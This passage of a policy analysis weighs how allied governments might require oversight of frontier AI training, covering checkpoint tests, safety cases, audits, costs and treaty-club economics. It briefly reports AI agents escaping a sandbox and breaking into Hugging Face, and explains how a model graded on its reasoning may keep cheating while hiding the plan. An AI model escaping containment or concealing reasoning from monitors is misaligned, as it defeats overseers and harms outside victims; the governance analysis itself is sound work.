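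OpenAI tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment in which its agents worked, but the agents later escaped through flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI might well have met a process duty in June and still broken a result duty in July. A common requirement will need both kinds of duty, and the candidates below differ considerably in cost.

### Tests at set points in training

The developer saves a copy of the unfinished model at an agreed point. Testers give the copy extra training to bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary use may not reveal, and score it with and without safeguards. If the score passes a limit set beforehand, the developer must add protections or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the company policies it compares typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment, so a law would build on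 existing practice.

The spacing of the tests matters a great deal. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing, which helps with the erosion described above. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defends close spacing by pointing to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. That ability emerged fully within a fivefold rise in compute, so another ability might change a model's risks within a threefold rise or less.

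If a training run grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a rule that requires a test each time compute doubles leads to tests at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that requires a test at each fivefold increase leads to only one, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model that became dangerous just after that test would train for nearly half the run before being tested again.

### A safety case before the run continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but call the debate about them in frontier AI nascent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer would also have to justify training a model.

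In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The fullest account of the procedure is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team sets out how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the file, and any one of them can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

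That last provision matters because safety cases become outdated quickly. OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on October 1 with new safeguards and no internet access. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the company's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI's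 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases.

Everyone with a veto under this procedure works for OpenAI. A law could keep the procedure but also require that the file and the dissent go to an outside regulator with the power to object within a fixed time.

### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a grader, usually another program, scores the attempt. Suppose the model writes that it is going to cheat and then cheats. If the grader reads that reasoning and lowers the score, the model may learn not to cheat. But it may instead learn to keep cheating and leave the plan out of its written reasoning, and anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch cheating will then miss it.

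The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. The graders judge its actions and results. Monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as what they find does not affect the score. OpenAI has good reason to protect the reasoning as evidence, since the monitors it later ran on the July records were very effective at flagging what the agents had done.

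Of the duties discussed here, this one looks the least burdensome, since it requires no pause and an inspector could check it in the training software. But because it regulates method, it will be useless if developers switch to models that do not reason in text people can read.

### Who checks

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". This standard is useful to drafters because allied governments have no reason to trust a requirement that nobody outside the company can verify. The rule on graders easily meets the standard, and tests at set points meet it if the records are reliable. An auditor can confirm that a safety case exists, but has to use judgment to assess its quality.

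The lightest check is self-reporting by companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers confidentially report to the US government each quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and report important changes within four business days. But ARI also wants outside assurance, because without it minimum safety standards would depend on "developer-made promises".

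An outside audit is stronger, provided the company does not choose what the auditor sees. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the July incident, but only the events from July 7 to 13. The agents' messages in May and the alert in June fell outside that period. Under the White House Accord, companies also choose their own auditors. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids government licensing. But it also lets a company choose a lenient auditor, so a common requirement should at least set the scope of an audit in law.

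Governments could also place evaluators inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for examiners like those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who monitor weapons production in contractors' factories. A resident examiner might have questioned the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. But examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its views, so governments would have to rotate them and prevent the company from controlling their pay.

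The strictest check is a government test that the model has to pass. In 2026, American officials had the power to intervene but no written standard for doing so. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the government's intervention took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. De Mooy adds that the White House plans to keep its testing framework secret. Allies cannot write a test into their own laws if the standard for passing it is secret.

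### What oversight might cost

In a hypothetical example, a training run costs $1 billion, all of it for computing, and a training requirement adds 5 percent to the computing and a six-week delay. The developer would pay $50 million for the extra computing and lose whatever six weeks are worth to it.

| Value of one week to the developer | Cost of a six-week delay | Cost of 5% more computing |
|---|---|---|
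| $2 million | $12 million | $50 million |
| $8.3 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $50 million | $300 million | $50 million |

Delay costs more than computing if each week is worth more than about $8.3 million to the developer. A developer that hopes to earn back its $1 billion within two years needs about $9.6 million a week, so delay will probably be the larger cost for most runs of this size. Delay would cost far more if the chips stood idle, because they cost $50 million a week in a 20-week run (the last row of the table uses this figure).

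A delay might only postpone these earnings, if the model sold just as well six weeks later. It probably would not, because rivals catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months, or 17 weeks. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. Three such delays in a row would use up all of it if no other work could go on in the meantime. (This assumes that the makers of open models keep their pace. Some of them learn from the leading models, and a delay at the frontier would slow them too.)

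The invented figures do not seem absurd next to OpenAI's own. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, which is the computing a model does to produce its outputs. Monitoring would therefore add 5 percent to a run's total compute if that inference made up a quarter of the run, and 15 percent if it made up three-quarters. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

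Since delay is so expensive, drafters should let developers use more computing to shorten it. A developer could keep training while testers examined the saved copy, and stop only if the copy failed. Some of that training might be wasted. But if this raised the extra computing to 8 percent and cut the delay to one week, the developer would gain more than it lost whenever a week was worth more than $6 million.

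Fist and colleagues want any such policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries. A common requirement can prevent that disadvantage only among the countries that adopt it.

### Agreeing on a rule and keeping it current

Allies can agree on a uniform rule or only on the common minimum described in the first section. A minimum leaves them room to experiment, but every requirement a country adds brings back some of the difference in cost, and a developer might have to wait for one country's extra review after another. Allies could combine minimum safeguards with a limit on waiting time, letting members add tests as long as all the tests finished within the same two weeks.

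A floor also limits dilution, the weakening of a rule to win votes. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that overriding a US president's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and that getting them might mean "watering down the rules to the point that they're not especially useful". If all the allies must agree on a common text, the most reluctant government can demand similar concessions. A uniform rule would hold every country to the weakened text, whereas a floor would let the others set stricter requirements.

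The opposite danger is that the requirement becomes obsolete, and ordinary standard-setting is badly suited to preventing that. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that the main international bodies typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can reopen one at any time. If the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, the rate cited in the first section, it would double eight times in that period. The agreement could state the duties and leave the tests and thresholds to a technical annex, which would lapse after, say, a year unless members renewed or revised it. A serious incident would trigger an earlier review. According to the same study, a small group of like-minded countries would probably respond faster and bring more expertise than a worldwide body, though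 with less legitimacy, and would be well suited to setting safety thresholds.

A rule can also become a formality if developers file safety cases that nobody reads critically. The dissent in OpenAI's procedure helps, but an employee may hesitate to write a harsh one. Auditors should be able to pick any claim in a safety case and demand the records behind it. That works only if the records are intact, and OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' work so that nobody can alter them later.

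### The companies as drafters

The companies may produce a text before governments do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the plan to a report by The Information that Stan's outlet did not verify. The authority would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to the report. Its enforcement powers are still unknown.

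The companies have the expertise, and they could revise a test in weeks. But they would be writing their own rules, with strong reason to favour tests that their models already pass and auditors that they already know. FINRA at least answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan reports that the AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and calls for Congress to create an expert public agency instead. Competitors that agree on safety measures also face antitrust risks (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

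All three companies are also American, so a parliament in Tokyo or Ottawa would have no say in what the companies wrote. But voluntary standards become binding when a law refers to them, so a government can adopt only the parts it wants. The authority's testing methods could go into the technical annex after the allies' own institutes had tried them. Governments should keep the power to choose the trigger and the auditor, and to stop a training run.

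## Checking whether countries gain by joining

A government might well be better off staying out of a common training requirement while others go ahead, so it should check this before joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten similar countries. A country that adopts the requirement loses 10 because training becomes slower and more expensive. The added safety is worth 2 to that country and 2 to each of the other nine, regardless of where their own developers stand.

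If all ten countries adopt the requirement, each gains 20 and gives up 10. But a country that drops out still gains 18 from the other nine and gives up nothing. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making one. All ten have the same incentive to drop out, and if they all do, each ends up with zero.

The problem is smaller for large countries, which capture more of the benefit of their own efforts. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) shows this with a simple model of carbon pricing. In the model, the efficient carbon price equals the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. A country acting alone charges that price multiplied by its share of world output, so a country with a tenth of world output charges a tenth of it. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, Nordhaus calculates that the average price would be about 12 percent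 of the efficient one.

### Agreements without penalties

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave. Economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies such treaties with two models. The first jointly determines who signs, what the treaty demands and what outsiders do. In the second, countries play the same game indefinitely and can renegotiate. Both models suggest that treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

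Barrett's *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a numerical version. Ten identical countries can cut pollution. Each country's net benefit is 10Q − 0.125q², where Q is the total cut and q is its own cut. Each outsider chooses the cut that maximises its own net benefit, while signatories choose the cut that maximises their joint net benefit.

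| Signatories | Cut by each signatory | Net benefit to a signatory | Net benefit to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | — | 200,000 |

When two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so only three countries sign. Their agreement achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

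When a country leaves, the remaining signatories punish it by cutting less, but with many countries this punishment is too weak. Barrett also tried other cost and benefit functions, and the number of signatories ranged from none to all. But when there were many countries, most of them signed only if there was little to gain from cooperating.

Nordhaus gets a similar result from his own equations, in which stable groups have two or three members. When he simulated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a club that did not penalise outsiders, it collapsed every time.

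### What a penalty changes

Barrett (1997) added trade to the problem in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*. In this model, governments decide how much to contribute to a global public good, while firms sell into separate national markets. A credible threat of trade sanctions may bring about full cooperation without any country having to restrict trade, provided the treaty has a minimum-participation clause, so that it takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

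Nordhaus estimated how large a penalty would need to be. His model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which pursues its own national income. Club members must charge at least an agreed carbon price, and they place the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. He assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that members do not pay one another to join. Each region makes its decision once.

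He tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. For each combination, a computer started with some set of members and repeatedly picked a random group of regions to switch sides. If every region in the group gained from switching, the computer kept the change. It stopped when it could find no such group, which happened in all but six combinations.

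With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 per ton, a tariff of two or three percent brought in nearly every region. At $50, the club achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains with a 5 percent tariff. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining.

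In an example from Nordhaus, the United States decides whether to join a club that has a $25 carbon price and already includes the other rich countries. Without a tariff, joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off. Avoiding the tariffs it would face as an outsider accounts for only $15.6 billion of that change. The other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders as a member, and this gain disappears if everyone joins.

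A total ban on trade with outsiders is less dependable. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and environmental damage. In some cases the threat of an embargo stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have failed. In others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

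### A club with a tipping point

The invented example from the start of this section can now include a penalty for staying outside the club. An outsider loses 16s, where s is the share of relevant trade (in chips, computing services and AI products, say) that belongs to current members. A country benefits from other members' safety whether or not it joins, so that benefit does not affect its choice. It joins if 2 − 10 + 16s is at least zero.

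| Club's share of trade (s) | Penalty on an outsider | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 6.4 |

Countries would rather stay out when s is below the tipping point of 0.5 and join when it is above. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one with no countries in the club and one with all of them in it. Barrett compares joining under such sanctions to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what enough of the others are doing, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

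If one country has 60 percent of the trade and stays out, s cannot exceed 0.4 and the penalty cannot exceed 6.4, even if all nine others join. Only the other eight can penalise a member that leaves, and if the nine have equal shares, those eight have about 36 percent of the trade. The member would lose about 5.7 in penalties and save a net 8, so it would gain about 2.3 by leaving. Each departure lowers s and makes the next one more attractive, until nobody is left, even though each of the nine would have gained 8 if they had all stayed.

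The nine could keep the club together by raising the penalty from 16s to 23s, or by writing a requirement that cost each country 7.6 or less. They could also offer a benefit that only members receive. For example, if accepting one another's test results saved each member 3, the tipping point would fall to about 0.31 and the club would hold together. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. The example shows only which quantities a government would need to estimate.

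### How many countries have to join first

Even if a full club would benefit everyone, no country wants to join first. With ten countries of equal size, the first to join gives up 10, gets back 2 and has no partners to help it penalise anyone. A minimum-participation clause solves this by suspending the duties and penalties until enough countries have ratified, so governments can sign early without taking that loss.

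The example also shows that the clause should require at least six countries. Five countries have half the trade, which is enough to make a sixth willing to join. But each of the five has only four partners, who together have 40 percent of the trade, so it would gain 1.6 by leaving. With six members, each has five partners and breaks even. Requiring seven would leave some room for error.

The treaty's condition for taking effect should count trade rather than countries. If one of ten countries has 60 percent of the trade, the other nine are 90 percent of the countries, but a treaty that took effect with only those nine would soon collapse. Requiring the countries that join to have more than 40 percent of the trade prevents this, although it gives the largest country a veto.

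That veto can also be a reason to join. If the other nine are already in, the large country faces a penalty of only 6.4 for leaving, less than the 8 it would save. But if its departure ends the agreement, it also loses the 18 it receives from the others' safety, so it is choosing between a net gain of 10 with the club and zero without it. The large country has reason to expect that its departure would end the agreement, because each remaining member would then gain by leaving too.

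Experience with conditional promises is discouraging. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) notes that Kyoto's emission limits became binding only once enough countries had ratified, and that this condition did little to change countries' behaviour. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the proposal. A minimum-participation clause can reassure countries that would gain if all joined, but it cannot make joining worthwhile for the rest.

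### Whether members would carry out the threat

Suppose now that cutting off an outsider costs the members 3 in lost sales, rather than nothing as before. Once a country has refused to join, they may prefer to keep selling to it. If the club has 80 percent of the trade, the penalty is 12.8, but a country that doubts the threat will discount it. Joining is worthwhile only if the country thinks the chance of punishment is at least 62.5 percent.

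Harsher penalties do not necessarily help. Barrett argues that they usually cost more to impose, so countries are less likely to believe they will be imposed. They can also provoke retaliation, especially if outsiders think the agreement is unfair. And countries that expect real penalties may demand weaker obligations before they sign.

In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs bring in more than they cost the members that impose them, as long as nobody retaliates, so members have an incentive to carry out the threat. Members that refuse to sell chips to outsiders lose sales and collect no tariff. His finding that small penalties are enough may therefore not hold for a club that withholds chips.

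But members may also punish an outsider to protect themselves. If an unpunished outsider would take business worth 5 from them, spending 3 to prevent this makes sense. Barrett thinks the fear of such leakage was the main reason countries believed the trade threat in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The same logic could apply to chips, since a developer cannot easily move a frontier training run to a country that lacks them. But the chipmakers' home countries would lose most of the sales while every member enjoyed the protection, so those countries might want compensation.

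Barrett argues that a credible punishment large enough to deter countries from staying out will also deter members from cheating, because the worst a member can do is ignore all its obligations and so act like an outsider. This assumes that the other members notice the cheating, which for a training requirement depends on access to the developer's records.

### How well AI fits the models

Few countries have frontier AI developers, which helps cooperation. Barrett concludes in the final chapter of *International environmental agreements reconsidered* that cooperation among a few countries should be able to produce substantial gains, though it may not. He mentions the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which succeeded with just four members. In his ten-country example, three countries sign, which would have been full participation if there had been only three countries.

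The countries in his model are identical, however, and their efforts add up. With AI, one careless developer might cause a disaster that nine careful countries could not prevent. This makes an incomplete club less valuable, but it could make joining much more valuable to the last country outside, since its own developers would be the remaining danger. Nordhaus did not model a catastrophic threshold and thinks one would raise different problems for designing a club.

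Concentrated supply chains make it easier to exclude outsiders. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) find in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the few large companies that supply most of the computing power for frontier training can probably recognise a large training run and estimate its compute from data they already have. These companies cannot currently tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test unless they have access to its code and data. So they would be better at enforcing an exclusion than at checking compliance.

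The concentration is also a problem for most allies, because all the leading computing companies that Heim and colleagues name are American or Chinese. A club of Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU would have a small share of the computing trade, but it would have customers that American developers want to keep.

Governments also disagree about the benefits. A country that values its own oversight at 2 has a tipping point of 0.5. Its tipping point rises to 0.625 if it values that oversight at 0, and falls to 0.25 if it values it at 6. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in the problem, which may need payment to join. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a free rider can also claim to see no danger.

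Nordhaus's model covers a single period, whereas AI could change the costs and penalties while governments are still negotiating. Kyoto's main commitments began eleven years after it was negotiated. If the cost of a training requirement doubled from 10 to 20 in that time and the penalty stayed the same, no country would join even if all the others had. Something similar happened in Nordhaus's results at $100 per ton, where costs rose sharply and the trade penalty did not. An outsider that learned to make its own chips would also weaken the club by reducing the penalty it faced.

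The United States most resembles the country with 60 percent of the trade. Most of the leading developers are there, so it would bear most of the oversight cost, while allies with few such developers would get much of the safety while spending very little. In the example, if the United States joined first, s would start at 0.6 and every other country would gain by following. If it stayed out, its allies would have to rely on access to their markets to influence American developers, who would compare the value of those markets with the cost of complying.

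### Whether oversight gives away a strategic lead

Many American officials and companies worry more about losing to China than about losing money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Vice President Vance, who told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". If leadership in AI brings military and intelligence advantages, a delay could harm a country far more than its developers' lost earnings would. An agreement among allies does little to reduce this risk while China remains outside it.

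In the example, suppose the United States values the lead it would lose at 4. It would then join only if the other members had at least 75 percent of the trade. If it valued the lead at more than 8, it would not join even if the other members had all the trade. The loss would be smaller if China adopted the same duties, so the argument is strongest against a club made up only of allies.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that deregulation does not make a country more secure. It argues that technical leads do not last, that good rules need not slow innovation, and that weaker safeguards leave a country more exposed.

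On technical leads, the article notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These figures come from a 2025 index and are now old. The narrow gap also lends some support to the opposing view, since a short delay can cause a developer to fall behind when its rivals are close. Even a brief lead might matter a great deal if the leader could use its models to speed up its own research.

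The claim about innovation is weaker. The article acknowledges that much of the relevant research concerns environmental regulation, and that research tells us little about pausing a training run. If countries gained more than they lost from their own oversight, they would adopt it without a club.

The argument about exposure is the most convincing. The article warns of cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A country's own developers can cause some of this harm at home, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another American company, in July 2026. Oversight may therefore be worth more to the country that adopts it than the 2 in the example, although this does not show that any particular requirement would work.

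*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models companies that can develop AI faster by skipping safety measures, at some risk of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. If skipping the measures makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, the model's payoffs imply that the companies as a group would be better off all taking them when the risk of disaster is above about 33 percent. Without regulation, however, they would settle on taking them only when the risk is above about 78 percent.

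Between those two figures, a regulator that catches careless companies can make all the companies better off. Below 33 percent, in the model, it slows them down without benefiting them. But the model includes only the companies' own payoffs, and including the harm to everyone else would lower the 33 percent threshold, perhaps by a lot. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent and counts only its industry's profits would therefore oppose the requirement, while one that puts the risk at 50 percent would want it even if it counted only those profits.

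## Using the G7 and its Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 gives governments that want a common training requirement a place to negotiate it and a text to start from. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks named after the city that hosted that year's summit. All seven governments endorsed it, including the United States, which refused to go further in 2026.

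### What the code asks of developers

Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the code as guidance that encourages developers to take 11 actions across the life of an AI system. Only some of these actions matter before release.

| Action | Bearing on training |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the system's life | Direct: covers development, with tests at several points |
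| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | None |
| 3. Publish the system's capabilities, limits and proper uses | Little: describes finished systems |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Some: incidents can happen during training |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Indirect: a policy may cover training |
| 6. Invest in physical security and cybersecurity | Direct: protects unreleased models |
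| 7. Label AI-generated content | None |
| 8. Put research into reducing risks first | Indirect |
| 9. Develop AI for problems such as climate and health | None |
| 10. Help develop international technical standards | Indirect: a standard could cover training tests |
| 11. Control input data and protect privacy and copyright | Direct, but about data rather than dangerous abilities |

The code's first action comes closest to a training requirement. It calls for testing by the developer and independent outsiders, in secure environments and at several points in the system's life, especially before release. The risks to test for include help with weapons and hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also calls for developers to keep records that let others trace development decisions.

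This resembles the tests at set points described in the third section, but the code sets no compute threshold, no schedule and no score at which a run should pause. A developer that ran a few quick tests in the last weeks before release could plausibly claim to have followed the code.

No company has to sign the code, no regulator supervises it, and each government may apply it in its own way. A company that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation, and probably little. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French trade-press article from June 2026, describes the code as still little known.

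### What companies report and nobody checks

The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to create a way for companies to report how they apply the code. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the launch to February 7, 2025, and the first 19 published responses to that April. By the end of 2025 there were 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in late May 2026.

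Organisations answer questions under seven themes: evaluating risks, managing risks and information security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling content, research and investment, and wider human interests. Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. Alliancy reports that the questions now differ somewhat between companies that build models, those that build applications and those that only use them. Training has no theme of its own. A developer can describe tests on unfinished models under the first theme, but it could instead describe only tests on finished products.

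The OECD publishes these reports without checking whether they are true. Its staff confirm only that the organisation is eligible, the form is complete and the links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD also warns that recognition under the framework neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. Suppose two developers both report that they test models during training, but one pays an outside team to spend a month on it and the other has an employee run a script overnight. A reader can tell them apart only if both describe their tests frankly.

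Participation has grown, though mostly in ways that matter little for frontier training. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 31 organisations had answered version 2.0 by October 2, 2026, up from 19 in the first round. Seven were Japanese both times, so the increase came from other countries. Version 2.0 also seeks to attract small and medium-sized firms, not just large model developers, according to *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (IT-Online, 2026). More than 50 companies had pledged to take part at launch. At least four more reports appeared in November, all from little-known organisations.

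A training requirement would concern only a handful of companies, and four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do not appear to be on the OECD's list of pledges for version 2.0. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere, which published reports on October 2, as well as Amazon and France's Mistral. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) shows that Anthropic and Google both reported in the first round. The four may still take part, since a company can report without pledging first and submissions stay open all year. But of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, only OpenAI seems to have pledged.

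The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published in December 2026, is the most detailed study of the new reports. It counts 26 organisations out of 31 that build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the other systems it can reach. This is worrying because the agents in the July 2026 accident at OpenAI escaped through flaws in the system around them, which an assessment of the model alone could easily have missed.

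These figures measure what organisations write down. An organisation may assess its systems carefully and forget to mention it, or describe an assessment that it rarely carries out.

Even an honest report may describe weak oversight. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute graded these frameworks rather than the companies' submissions to the OECD, but the frameworks contain much of what a developer would report, and better reporting would not supply a missing threshold.

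### The proposal for an American-led coalition

At a meeting in Paris on May 29, 2026, G7 digital ministers agreed to further discuss how to understand one another's methods of assessing AI risk, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. Those discussions could eventually help governments recognize each other's rules as equivalent, but the ministers did not commit to a common rule.

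Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, describes a closed-door lunch with President Trump and other leaders on June 17 at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, which Canada supported. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and the account relies on two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC.

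In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, but none of these measures concerned how companies train such models.

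American leadership would solve the hardest problem in the previous section's example, which is getting the largest country to join. Once it joins, every other country gains by following. But an American-led coalition would probably start from what the American government wants, and it has no binding training requirement. The proposal also came from companies that the coalition would regulate. They may sincerely want common rules and still prefer to negotiate them with a government that has so far relied on voluntary measures.

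### The September call

On September 21, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement with other leaders. The full text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They ask governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

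The signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing, though only governments can make testing mandatory. The testing would take place before deployment, so a model that a developer uses only internally might escape it. The third request is more useful for a training requirement, because a model can cross a capability threshold during training. However, the signatories set no thresholds, create no agency and make no binding commitments, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

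The Finnish list of signatories of September 21 has 22 names, two of them from Finland, covering 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published a version a day later with 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a larger group that includes China and India.

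AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected that a new agreement could take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that the organisation's director, Matthias Spielkamp, thinks the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking, making developers liable, and threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. These measures would be a reasonable response to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, where there was a victim and probably a broken law. They would do less about a careless training run that had not yet harmed anyone, because there is so little law on how developers oversee training, as described in the second section.

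### The October statement and the American refusal

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, spent the autumn trying to set up a permanent group of senior officials. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on September 22 that he had talked with his counterparts about a new organisation to deal with AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

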